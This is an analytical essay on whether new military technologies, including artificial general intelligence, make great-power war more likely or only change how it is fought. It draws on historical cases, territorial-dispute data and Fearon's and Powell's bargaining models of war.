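# Do New Military Technologies Make Great-Power War More Likely, or Only Change How It Is Fought?

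## What it means for a weapon to make war more likely

Scholars of international relations have long asked whether new weapons make war between great powers more likely. Nuclear weapons led them to ask whether major war had become obsolete. Levy (2002) recounts in *War and Peace* that the information technology of the 1990s led them to debate a "revolution in military affairs".

The question has come back because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) requires human-level performance across "a broad spectrum of tasks", while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires the level of the most competent humans. Superintelligence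 means AI far more capable than people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody can describe in much detail what such a system could do. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon calls the usual wording "more of a placeholder than a definition".

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to build AGI first could start a war, because leaders would have less time to decide in a crisis, would know less about which side was stronger, and might fear that the other side was about to pull ahead. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a state project to build superintelligence would probably provoke rivals into threatening or using force to stop it.

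Many security specialists argue that wars start over politics, territory and resolve (how much loss and risk a state will accept for what is in dispute), and that weapons mainly change how states fight. Four researchers at RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the military, examined six ways AI could contribute to a war and, according to RAND's summary of their article, found them unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that AGI would bring military advantages but calls them uncertain and "easy to overstate".

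In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that writers on preventive war over AI (attacking now because you expect the other side to be stronger later) "vary dramatically" in how likely they think it is. Some of this variation is real disagreement about probabilities, but some comes from people meaning different things by "war" and "cause".

### War, and the parts of a war

The data set *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy, 1994) counts a state as a great power if it plays a major role in international security, has high military capability relative to other states, can project that capability beyond its borders, and is seen as a great power by others. A great-power war has at least one great power fighting on each side. By that definition, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was not a great-power war, but an American war with China over Taiwan would be.

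Levy also requires an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year, to exclude long conflicts with little fighting. Military Strategy Magazine's *How Sanguine Can We Be about Great Power War* points out that any such cutoff is arbitrary, since a threshold of 1,000 deaths excludes a conflict that kills 999 people. More importantly, it argues that much of the research on why great powers will not fight actually explains why there will be no world war. A two-week naval war between the United States and China could also be a great-power war, and the horrors of 1939–45 are a weaker reason for leaders to rule it out.

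Onset is the start of a war, and conduct is how states fight it, including its methods, length, deadliness and outcome. Severity is the number of battle deaths, the part of conduct that scholars find easiest to count. Onset and severity can move in opposite directions, and over the long run they have. Levy's 2002 survey gives an average of about one great-power war per decade over five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century and arguably none after 1945. The wars that did happen grew steadily deadlier.

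A weapon affects whether a war starts through what leaders expect it to do when they decide whether to fight. Drones in Ukraine affected how the war was fought but not whether it began. Fearon credits Ukraine's early use of drones with helping it hold up Russian advances, but most of the drones used in the war reached the front after Russia invaded in February 2022, so they cannot have been a reason for the invasion. Drones may have played a different role in the Caucasus. Fearon writes that they also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and if Azerbaijan's leaders were counting on that help when they decided to attack, then drones were among the causes of that war. Neither was a great-power war.

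Escalation is harder to classify. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008) defines it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. It can happen before anyone has fired a shot, and it need not end in shooting. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch research institute HCSS, counts over 450 international crises since the First World War, 45% of which involved no violence.

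Once a war has begun, escalation does a lot to determine its size. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, write x_t for the battle deaths in year t and define an escalation factor

λ_t = x_{t+1} / x_t

which is above 1 when the fighting gets worse from one year to the next. Take a war that kills 2,000 soldiers in its first year and lasts four years. If the factor stays at 1, the war kills 8,000, close to the median of 7,900 for wars between states since 1823. If the factor is 2 every year, it kills 2,000 + 4,000 + 8,000 + 16,000 = 30,000. That would put it in the deadliest quarter of such wars, where the cutoff is 26,625 deaths according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The two wars look identical for the first twelve months. So a weapon could turn small wars into large ones without adding a single war to the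 count. Clauset and colleagues also report that, in past research on civil wars, the factors that go with onset have correlated poorly with severity.

Onset and escalation overlap when a smaller war draws in the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that smaller conflicts preceded the worst great-power wars of the twentieth century or became entangled with them. In the summer of 1914 Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia, and within days Germany, Russia, France and Britain had joined. Their entry escalated Serbia's war and also began a war among the great powers. A weapon that made small wars harder to contain would therefore make great-power war more likely, even if it directly affected only how states fight the small ones.

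### Three claims about technology

Someone who says that technology causes war, or denies it, may have any of three claims in mind.

- The main-cause claim: technology is the main reason wars happen.
- The probability claim: technology changes the chance of war when the political dispute stays the same.
- The conduct claim: technology changes how wars go and has no effect on whether they start.

The claim that weapons are the main cause of war is the easiest to attack. Clausewitz called war a continuation of politics by other means, and Levy takes this to mean that an explanation of war has to show why leaders chose force over other ways of getting what they wanted. Two states with nothing to quarrel about are unlikely to fight, however well armed they are. Britain and France both have nuclear missiles, but neither fears an attack from the other.

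Even if all of this is true, a weapon can still make war more likely. Drivers are to blame for most car crashes, but worn tires make a crash more likely for the same driver on the same wet road.

Suppose two great powers with no serious quarrel have a 1 in 10,000 chance of going to war in any given year, that a bitter territorial dispute raises this to 2 in 100, and that a new weapon then raises it to 3 in 100. The dispute is the main cause, since it multiplies the risk by 200 and the weapon multiplies it by only 1.5. But if each year's risk is independent of the last, the weapon raises the chance of war over ten years from about 18% to about 26%, which is a very large difference when the war would be between nuclear powers.

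In symbols, the probability claim is that

P(war | dispute, new weapon) ≠ P(war | dispute, old weapon)

and the conduct claim is that the two sides are equal. The inequality can run either way, since a weapon might also make war less likely. Equality is a demanding thing to assert. It requires that leaders deciding whether to fight take no account at all of what the new weapon would do for them or to them, or else that its various effects on their decision happen to cancel out.

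Few specialists who have written about AGI seem to hold the conduct claim in that strict form. RAND's six pathways, which include shifts in the balance of power, attacks meant to prevent such shifts, and military accidents, are all ways AI could affect the onset of war. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of preventive war over AGI is "low in absolute terms", which leaves open how much AGI adds to the risk. The 3% a year in the invented example is also low in absolute terms. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of an effect that both camps allow for, even though the slogans suggest a dispute about whether weapons or politics cause wars.

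Political explanations can also fail to account for when a war happens. Levy separates three things that scholars try to explain: why war keeps recurring, why it is more common at some times than at others, and why a particular war broke out. A constant condition can help explain why war recurs, but not why its frequency varies. Levy makes this point about anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, which existed in peaceful and violent years alike. The same logic applies to a long-running dispute. Beijing and Washington have been at odds over Taiwan since the middle of the last century without going to war over it. If they went to war in 2030, the dispute would explain what the war was about, but not why it came in 2030 rather than 2010. Either chance intervened or something changed, which might be a new leader, a declaration of independence, or a weapon.

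### Same states, same dispute, different weapons

A weapon makes war more likely if the same two states, with the same dispute and the same leaders, would go to war more often with it than without it. Any difference is the weapon's effect. The comparison is counterfactual because at least one of the two cases never happened.

Fearon's discussion of North Korea has this form and relies on two ideas. The first is deterrence, which means dissuading someone from an act, usually by threatening significant punishment (Council on Foreign Relations). A state can also deter an attack by making it look likely to fail. The second is that how much deterrence a state needs depends on how badly the other side wants to attack. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018) found that weakly motivated aggressors were easy to deter and intensely motivated ones were sometimes impossible to deter.

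A secure second strike is a nuclear force that can survive an attack and retaliate. States can get one by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, so that an attacker cannot count on destroying them all at once. When both sides have one, neither can disarm the other, and whoever starts a nuclear war has to expect to lose cities.

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's. Fearon argues that before the nuclear age, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless it had another major power as an ally. With a reasonable ability to retaliate after an attack, it is quite safe from invasion. Nuclear weapons thus change the prospect of war even when the state is otherwise the same.

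The argument is persuasive, but it rests on reasoning about what invaders would want. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the half century before that either, so the dates alone show no effect of the bomb. For most of that half century it had China as an ally, and it could have bombarded Seoul, which is close to the border, with ordinary artillery.

This kind of comparison works less well for great-power war because there are very few cases. Besides Levy's three wars in the twentieth century, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* counts only five large wars between states of any kind from 1940 to 2003. Weapons also seldom change while everything else stays the same. The atomic bomb arrived in the same year that the Second World War ended, with Germany and Japan in ruins and two superpowers replacing half a dozen rival powers. Any of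 these changes could explain why there has been no third world war.

Expecting a war can also lead states to buy weapons, so arms and wars would tend to occur together even if arms had no influence on the decision to fight. To tell which caused which, a scholar would need cases where a weapon appeared for reasons unrelated to any dispute, and such cases are uncommon.

Comparing the years before and after a weapon entered service can also mislead. In another paper in the Kreps and colleagues collection, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A government might attack to stop a weapon that does not exist yet and might never have worked, and the comparison would wrongly count that war as one the weapon had no part in causing.

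The comparison also requires the dispute to stay the same, but a technology can change the dispute. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen the existing tensions over the island. If AI makes those chips more valuable, both powers have more reason to care who controls Taiwan. Comparing a world with AGI to a world without it would miss that effect if the value of Taiwan were held fixed.

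## The argument that politics, territory and resolve decide whether wars start

The claim that weapons affect only how states fight usually rests on an argument about why they fight at all. Its defenders seldom write it out in full, but it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders choose war to settle a political dispute.
2. The dispute, and each side's resolve, do not come from weapons.
3. Leaders who want a war adapt to the weapons they have.
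4. So new weapons change how states fight and have no effect on whether wars start.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, because the third premise is only about leaders who already want a war. Other leaders would like what a war might win them but hold back because they expect to lose, and a new weapon could change their minds. To rule this out, the argument would also need to assume that a leader's chances of winning do not affect the decision to fight. Hardly anyone believes that, and even Michael Howard and Geoffrey Blainey, historians who deny that arms races cause wars, do not.

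### Why leaders choose war

The first premise goes back to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* appeared in 1832. He described war as a clash of major interests "resolved by bloodshed", and thought only the bloodshed set it apart from other conflicts. He also held that the value of the political goal should determine how much a state sacrifices for it and for how long, which is close to what scholars now mean by resolve.

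Howard, who translated *On War* into English with Peter Paret, developed the idea in a 1984 essay. He wrote that wars begin with "conscious and reasoned decisions", because both sides calculate that they can achieve more by fighting than by staying at peace. He had never found an accidental war in the historical record. Leaders often get a war they did not expect, and Howard guessed that at least half of them got a result they did not expect, but neither means that they started the war by mistake.

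Blainey, an Australian historian, reached the same view in *The Causes of War*, his 1973 study of three centuries of wars. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition, quotes Blainey's remark that leaders often do not intend "the length and bloodiness of the war". In his view, then, leaders start wars deliberately, even when the fighting gets out of hand. This is good evidence about wars that took weeks to begin, but weaker evidence about a war that might begin with missiles half an hour from their targets.

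But leaders who calculate have to consider their chances as well as their aims, and Blainey's theory centers on those chances. According to a review for the Hoover Institution, Blainey thinks wars start when two states in a serious dispute disagree about which is stronger. If they agree on who would win, the weaker side gives way without a fight. War is very likely if both expect an easy victory, and unlikely if neither is confident or both expect to win only after a long struggle.

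Blainey lists seven things that go into a leader's estimate. The first is military strength and the ability to use it where the war would take place. The others are what outside countries will do, how united each side is at home, memories of the last war, whether the economy can sustain the war, nationalism and ideology, and the leaders' personalities. Weapons are only part of the first, which is a fair reason to think that writers on technology exaggerate their importance. Weapons can still matter, though, because a small change in an estimate can change a close decision.

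The First World War shows how much could depend on beliefs about weapons. In the late 1890s Ivan Bloch, a banker in Warsaw, published six volumes predicting that rapid, accurate gunfire would force soldiers into trenches and make the next great war long and deadly. Most military experts expected a short war, and Lehmann points out that policy makers ignored Bloch. If they had believed him, war would have been less likely in 1914 by Blainey's own rule, even with the same alliances and quarrel in the Balkans.

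A specialist could answer that the guns existed in 1914 and the leaders went to war anyway, moved by an optimism that had political sources. The Hoover Institution's review quotes Bethmann Hollweg, then Germany's chancellor, who blamed the country's rapid development for tempting Germans to overestimate their strength. This is a good answer for 1914, since leaders can misread a weapon so badly that its real properties have no influence on them. But even on this account, what leaders believe about weapons affects whether they fight. Those beliefs are sometimes accurate, and are more likely to be when a weapon's effects are as plain as those of a hydrogen bomb.

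Howard wrote that it is very hard to argue that a leader has more to gain by fighting when war would probably bring nuclear attacks on the leader's own country. Societies had accepted killing as an instrument of policy, he wrote, "but not, as yet, suicide". For this reason he doubted that abolishing nuclear weapons would be entirely a good thing. Blainey gave the bomb less credit for peace, but still expected peace to last while no superpower believed it could win by using its arsenal. Both positions contradict the claim that weapons have no effect on whether wars start.

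A new weapon can also make the odds of winning harder to judge. Lehmann thinks leaders who cannot work out their chances will probably do nothing. Under Blainey's theory, they could instead go to war, because each side may decide that the odds favor it.

### What states fight over

The best evidence for the second premise comes from research on territory. Since the 1980s political scientists have used a large collection of militarized disputes, cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, sorted these disputes by whether the challenger wanted to change a border, another state's policy, or its government. Disputes over territory were generally the most likely to become wars. Disputes over policy became wars less often than disputes did on average. Disputes over who should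 govern exceeded the average rate only after 1945 or when two minor powers faced each other alone.

Neighbors have more chances to fight and more borders to quarrel over, so the pattern might only reflect which countries are neighbors. But territory seems to add to the danger beyond the effect of sharing a border. Later scholars cite Hensel (1996), in *Charting A Course To Conflict*, among others, for this finding.

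Data on armed disputes leave out quarrels in which nobody threatened force. To fill this gap, Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay looked for every case in which a government officially claimed a specific piece of land held by another state. *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001* lists 843 such claims, of which 353 (41.9%) led to at least one militarized dispute and 232 (27.5%) led to at least one in which someone was killed.

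They also scored how much each territory mattered, on an index from 0 to 12. A claim gets one point per side for each of six features: valuable resources, a strategic location, a resident population, status as part of the homeland, ties of identity such as religion or language, and a record of governing the territory in the past two centuries.

| Importance of the territory | Claims | Led to a militarized dispute | Led to a dispute with deaths |
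|---|---|---|---|
| High (8–12) | 402 | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| Moderate (5–7) | 356 | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| Low (1–4) | 85 | 17.7% | 7.1% |

Claims to the most important places led to deadly disputes more than five times as often as claims to the least important. A deadly dispute may be a single border skirmish, so these are not rates of war. Still, the index of importance separates the dangerous claims from the safe ones fairly well without including weapons, so predictions of where states will fight should start with what they are fighting over.

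In the same table, about 60% of the claims in the top group led to no deaths, so the dispute alone leaves much unexplained. Of the 736 claims that had ended by 2001, roughly a third ended in negotiation between the two sides. About a quarter ended in conquest, even though Frederick and colleagues counted treaties that merely confirmed battlefield results as conquest.

Scholars who study territory accept this. Vasquez and Henehan call territory an underlying cause of war, meaning that it creates the conditions for war but is not enough to cause one. In a presidential address to the International Studies Association, Vasquez argued that whether a territorial dispute leads to war depends on how states handle it, and that war becomes more likely as they resort to power politics.

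The politics of a territorial dispute can change even when the dispute lasts for decades. A new government may care more about the land, or an ally may promise support. Frederick and colleagues record the importance of each claim year by year because it can rise and fall while the map stays the same. This gives specialists a reply to the objection that a long dispute cannot explain why war comes in a particular year. Political changes can explain the timing of some wars without reference to weapons.

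Weapons may still contribute to the risk of war, since Senese and Vasquez, two of the scholars most associated with the territorial explanation, also count arms races as a risk. In *Assessing the Steps to War* (2005), they expect the danger to rise as states with a territorial dispute form alliances, clash repeatedly and build up their forces against each other. In *The Steps to War*, they used disputes from 1816 to 2001 and found that war became significantly more likely as territory, alliances, rivalry and arms races combined.

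Howard gives the best reply to this, that an arms race measures a rivalry but does not cause it. Around 1900 Germany began building a battle fleet to challenge Britain's. British diplomats, and some German ones, kept telling Berlin that the intention behind the ships alarmed London more than the ships themselves. About a decade after the First World War began, Britain gave up its naval supremacy to the United States without a fight. Both countries' growing navies had threatened that supremacy, but Britain treated only Germany as an enemy.

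This is a strong case for the importance of politics, but Britain would have worried much less about a German intention to challenge the Royal Navy if Germany had had no ships. In Howard's own account, the fleet made the British aware of the growth of German power, and they went to war in 1914 because they feared that power. The American comparison shows that a fleet is not enough to cause a war, but Britain might still have been less ready to fight a Germany without one.

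Howard's view of what states fight about makes the second premise even harder to defend. Howard wrote that states go to war as often as not to protect their ability to act independently, and not over any particular issue. Blainey goes further and treats all war aims as "varieties of power". If states fight over power, weapons are part of the stakes, because they are part of power. Howard traces how the sources of power changed, from land and population to efficient taxation, then mass armies and railways. Before 1914 French money was helping Russia build railways that would let it use its huge population in a war. German staff officers despaired when they calculated the effect, so technology helped create their fear of Russia.

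Sometimes the immediate dispute is over a weapon, as in 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union clashed over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The specialists answer that the missiles mattered because they were Soviet, and that Washington would not have risked war over British ones. That is surely right, and it shows that the rivalry was necessary for the crisis, but there would also have been no crisis that October without the missiles.

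Technology can also change what is worth fighting for. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, suggests that the economic changes behind new weapons may lead states to fight over different things or for different reasons. Oil fields, for example, mattered little to navies that ran on coal. States that later fought over oil would be doing so because of a technology, even if a specialist could still call the dispute political.

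### Adapting to new weapons

The third premise is the most plausible of the three over long periods. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *War and the Engineers*, a review of a book by the political scientist Keir Lieber, describes Lieber's view that powerful militaries quickly learn to use new technology for whatever their governments want, whether attack or defense. Their opponents learn as well. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* remarks that a machine gun would devastate ancient Greek infantry, but a world that can make machine guns is unlikely to have anyone left fighting with spears. The exceptions, such as the Spanish conquest of Mexico or the British victory at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, involved societies whose technology was far more unequal than that of great powers usually is.

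States do not all adapt at the same speed, however. The review cites research on the German army, which spent the years between the world wars reorganizing and experimenting before it defeated France in 1940. Adaptation explains why few weapons give one state a permanent lead, but even a lead that will disappear in five years may matter a lot to a leader deciding whether to fight.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is probably the dispute most likely to bring two great powers to war, and it fits the political argument well. Japan ruled the island from 1895 to 1945. In 1949 China's Nationalist government retreated there after losing the civil war to the Communists. The People's Republic has claimed Taiwan ever since but has never governed it. Most people in Taiwan do not want Beijing to rule them. The United States sells the island arms but has not promised to fight for it.

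Taiwan scores roughly 9 out of 12, at least, on the index that Frederick and colleagues use. It gets 8 points for being strategically placed, well populated, part of the homeland for both governments and tied to the identity of both. Taipei's record of governing the island adds a ninth, before counting resources or the Qing dynasty's rule until 1895.

Sovereignty and domestic politics seem likely to decide whether Beijing uses force against Taiwan. A 2005 Chinese law authorizes "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major incident would lead to secession, or if no possibility of peaceful unification remains. All three conditions are political, and none refers to the military balance. The Communist Party has also told Chinese citizens for generations that Taiwan will return, so a leader who appeared to have lost it for good might not stay in power.

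In 1950 Mao's odds of taking Taiwan changed abruptly while the dispute over the island stayed the same. That January President Truman said the United States would not intervene in China's civil war, and Mao's army prepared to invade. In June North Korea attacked the South, Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, and the invasion never came, although Mao wanted the island as much as before. Yet this also supports the specialists, because the United States already had the ships in January but was not willing to use them until June.

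Some invented numbers show how aims and odds combine. Suppose a Chinese leader values taking Taiwan at 100, leaving things as they are at 0, and a failed invasion at −300. If p is the chance of success, an invasion is worth

100p − 300(1 − p) = 400p − 300

which is better than 0 only if p is above 75%. A leader who puts the odds at 60% will wait.

Now suppose Taiwan declares independence, and the leader values living with that at −100. Invasion is then the better choice at any p above 50%, so the leader attacks at the same 60%, although no weapon has changed. Without the declaration, a new weapon that raised p from 60% to 80% would also have led the leader to attack, but one that raised it from 40% to 60% would not.

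The political argument is strongest if accepting independence would be as bad for the leader as losing the war. Both outcomes are then worth −300, so the leader will attack if there is any chance of success, and a change in the military balance will prevent the war only if it makes success impossible. If Beijing ever sees its choice this way, specialists will be right that weapons hardly matter to the decision. But Beijing has tolerated a separate government in Taipei for more than 75 years, which suggests that it has not seen its choice this way for most of that time, and that its chances of winning have been one of its reasons to wait.

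Specialists could still say that those chances depend mainly on whether America would fight, and that this is a question of resolve, as it was in 1950. It largely is, but Washington would also have to consider what it could lose. If China could reliably sink American ships a thousand miles from its coast, it would have better odds against an American fleet, and an American president would have more reason not to send one.

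## How weapons enter the decision in the bargaining model of war

The Taiwan example left out what the other side might offer. If Taipei and Washington could see that Beijing's odds of winning were now good enough to make an invasion worthwhile, they could offer a concession that Beijing preferred to war, which might also be better for them than a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that the central puzzle about war is why states do not avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing beforehand on roughly what the war would have decided.

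Good odds of winning do not explain why a state fights instead of settling, because they also give the other side a reason to offer more. Fearon's bargaining model helps distinguish weapons that affect whether states reach a settlement from those that affect only its terms.

### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let cA and cB be what the war would cost each side, as shares of the territory's value. War is then worth

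p − cA to A, and 1 − p − cB to B.

If they settle and A gets a share x, B gets 1 − x. A prefers this to war if x is above p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is above 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being below p + cB. So both sides prefer peace to war whenever A's share is between

p − cA and p + cB.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so it exists as long as war has any cost. These costs also reflect resolve. They are measured as shares of the prize's value, so a state that values the territory highly has a low cost even if it expects to lose many soldiers.

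Now let each side's cost be 0.1. If p is 0.5, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If a new weapon raises A's chance of winning to 0.8, the range shifts to between 0.7 and 0.9 but is still 0.2 wide. B will not like giving up 70% of the territory, but it would keep 0.3, and a war would be worth only 0.1 to it. A stronger weapon alone therefore changes the terms of peace but leaves as much room for a peaceful deal as before. This result is the best theoretical support for the specialists' position.

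B still has to make the concession. If the two states had split the territory equally, A would now rather fight, for an expected 0.7, than keep its half. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) studied two states that exchange offers while each is unsure how willing the other is to fight. The risk of war was zero when the existing division was close to the balance of power, and it generally grew as the gap between them widened. If so, a weapon that raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 makes war more likely if A holds half the territory, but less likely if A already holds 80% of it.

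Not every model gives this result. In a version of Fearon's model where state A makes a single demand and state B must accept it or fight, a stronger A demands more, but the risk that B refuses stays the same unless A is already demanding everything. Statistical studies also disagree. Powell cites some that found war less likely between equally powerful states, some that found it less likely between unequal ones, and some that found no relationship.

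Besides moving p, a weapon can change the costs of war, make the odds uncertain, give an advantage to whoever strikes first, or shift power quickly.

### Changing what war costs

The costs of war create the bargaining range, so a weapon that lowers those costs narrows it. If robots replaced soldiers and cut each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.02, the range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.04. A settlement would still exist, but a small misjudgment could now lead one side to demand more than the other would accept. Weapons that make war more destructive, such as hydrogen bombs, widen the range.

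A wider bargaining range does not always make war less likely, though. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) describes a game in which each state can try to seize part of the territory and make itself unable to back down. If only one succeeds, the other gives way, and it gives up more if war would be worse. A higher cost of war therefore makes a seizure more tempting. That makes war more likely in this game, because if both states succeed at once, neither can retreat and they fight.

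Weapons also affect the cost of peace, because states have to pay for the forces that deter an attack. In the model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), at least one of two patient states prefers to fight if the war would destroy less than they spend on deterring each other. For example, a war might permanently destroy 10% of their combined resources, while deterrence takes 12% every year. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war".

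### Making the odds uncertain

Suppose B has a new weapon that nobody has used in battle. B knows whether it works, but A thinks it is equally likely to work or fail. A's chance of winning a war is 0.2 if the weapon works and 0.8 if it fails. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins.

B will give up at most 0.3 of the territory if the weapon works and as much as 0.9 if it does not. A can ask for 0.3 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 0.9, which B will accept if the weapon does not work. If it does work, B will refuse, and A will fight a war worth only 0.1 to A. The larger demand brings A 0.5 on average, so A makes it, and half the time there is a war. If A knew whether the weapon worked, it would ask for the most B would give up, and B would agree.

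B cannot solve this by telling A that the weapon works, because B would say the same if it didn't. Demonstrating the weapon might convince A, but it might also teach A how to defend against it. In Fearon's example, Japan in 1904 could not have told an overconfident Russia how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to succeed. So weapons that depend on secrecy should be worse for peace than equally strong weapons that a state can safely reveal. An expensive weapon can even help keep the peace, because buying it is one way for a state to show that its threat is serious.

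Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with than uncertainty about resolve. If A and B agree on p and are unsure only about each other's costs, a mediator can propose giving A exactly p. Both sides will accept, because each gets the share it would expect from a war without bearing the costs of fighting. In the example of the untested weapon, no single division is certain to avoid war, because B will give up at most 0.3 if the weapon works, but A expects 0.4 from fighting. Baliga and Sjöström report a general result that when states have private information about their military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. This is a reason to think that weapons matter separately from resolve.

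Still, uncertainty cannot explain every war. Powell points out that because Britain had learned more about what Hitler wanted, it became surer in 1939 that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Even states that understand each other perfectly may fail to settle if one cannot trust the other to keep the deal. Scholars call this a commitment problem, and weapons can create one in two ways.

### Rewarding the first strike

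Fearon compares states to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would gain from leaving each other alone, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so.

Let pF be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and pS its chance if B does. A will keep to a settlement only if its share is at least pF − cA, and B only if A's share is at most pS + cB. No settlement satisfies both if

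pF − pS > cA + cB.

Suppose war costs each side 0.1 of the territory's value. If A wins with probability 0.55 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, both sides prefer peace to attacking when A's share is between 0.45 and 0.55. This range is half as wide as it would be without the first-strike advantage. If the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, each side needs at least 0.55 of the territory to prefer peace, so no division satisfies both.

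Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. European leaders in 1914 thought striking first was very valuable, yet they had been living in peace with the same weapons. He finds it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other causes of war more dangerous.

Fear can make a first-strike advantage more dangerous than the formula implies. Baliga and Sjöström consider states that are unsure of each other's motives and face a small chance that the other side will attack no matter what. States that would lose fairly little by attacking then strike first as a precaution. This gives slightly more reluctant states a reason to strike too, and so on. Under some conditions every state attacks, even though nearly all would have preferred peace.

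### Shifting power quickly

Suppose A is stronger than B today, but B is developing a weapon that will make it stronger tomorrow. The territory is worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps the territory for both periods. A's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and p2 in the second.

If A attacks now, it expects 2p1 − cA. If it waits, B can offer it at most the whole territory in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, suppose that A makes the offer. B will accept anything worth at least as much to it as war, so A can keep p2 + cB. The most A can get from peace is therefore 1 + p2 + cB, and A attacks if

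2p1 − cA > 1 + p2 + cB,

or, rearranged,

p1 − p2 > (1 − p1) + cA + cB.

The left side is how much A's chance of winning will fall. The right side is larger when war costs more and when A is less likely to win now.

| A's chance now | A's chance later | Cost to each side | A's payoff from war now | Most A can get from peace | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.25 | Attacks |
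| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.55 | Settles |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 | Settles |

In the case where A attacks, both sides would have done better if A had instead received 70% of the territory in each period. A would have 1.4 instead of the 1.35 it expects from war, and B would have 0.6 instead of 0.55. But in the second period B could expect 0.75 from fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.3. A knows this in advance, and B can do nothing in the first period to make a promise of 70% in the second believable.

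Fearon draws two conclusions from a version of this model with many periods. First, the states fight even though they agree about which of them is stronger, which Blainey's theory does not allow for. Second, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and it need not fear an attack. Fearon also lets the rising state make the offers, which makes war more attractive to A. In the two-period example, A would then get only 0.15 in the second period, and peace would be worth at most 1.15.

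The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In a three-period version of the example, where war costs each side 0.15, if A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.2 after the first period and stays there, war in the first period is worth 1.95 to A and peace at most 1.55, so A attacks. If the chance falls to 0.45 in the second period and 0.2 in the third, peace can be worth up to 2.05 to A, more than war, because B is still weak enough in the second period to have to give A a large share. A weapon that arrives all at once is therefore more dangerous than one that spreads through an army over decades, even if the final balance of power is the same.

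Powell gives a general rule, that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the states would save by avoiding war. For two very patient states facing a single permanent shift, this means that war follows if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the change in the chance of winning and d is the fraction of the territory's value that a war would destroy for good. If war would destroy 10%, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 20%, the shift has to be more than 25 points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. So even a weapon that promises one side a huge advantage need not lead to a preventive war if the war itself would be ruinous enough.

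Powell shows that the first-strike problem follows the same logic. A state that negotiates when it could attack gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately shifts power toward the rival.

Concessions can shift power too. If B gives up a mountain pass, B becomes easier to attack, and A may use its new strength to demand more. The same problem arises if A demands that B abandon a weapon. B might prefer giving up the weapon to fighting a war if this were A's last demand, but A cannot promise that it will be. A rising state that fears an attack, however, has a reason to limit its growth or share the sources of its new strength, and Fearon notes that European states sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains to avoid such attacks. Sharing works only if the source of strength is something a state can reliably hand over.

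### Objections to the model

The model treats each state as a single person who bears all the costs of a war, but in fact leaders decide whether to fight, and soldiers and taxpayers bear the costs. Fearon considers this separation very important in practice but leaves it out to find out why states would fight even without it. A leader who bears few of the costs has a lower cA than the country does, which narrows the bargaining range. If a war would help the leader stay in office, the range can disappear.

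In Powell's model of a state run by a faction, a stronger weapon can cause a war even if everyone knows exactly what it can do, which undermines the result that supports the specialists. As an example with invented numbers, suppose war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. A's ruling faction takes nine-tenths of whatever A gets if it stays in office, and one-tenth if it loses office. Its chance of staying is 50% in peacetime and 60% after a victory, and it gets nothing if A is defeated. When A has a 50% chance of winning the war, the faction wants at least 52% of the territory and B will give up as much as 55%, so they can settle. If a new weapon raises A's chance of winning to 80% and changes nothing else, the faction wants almost 84% but B will give up only 82%, so they cannot settle.

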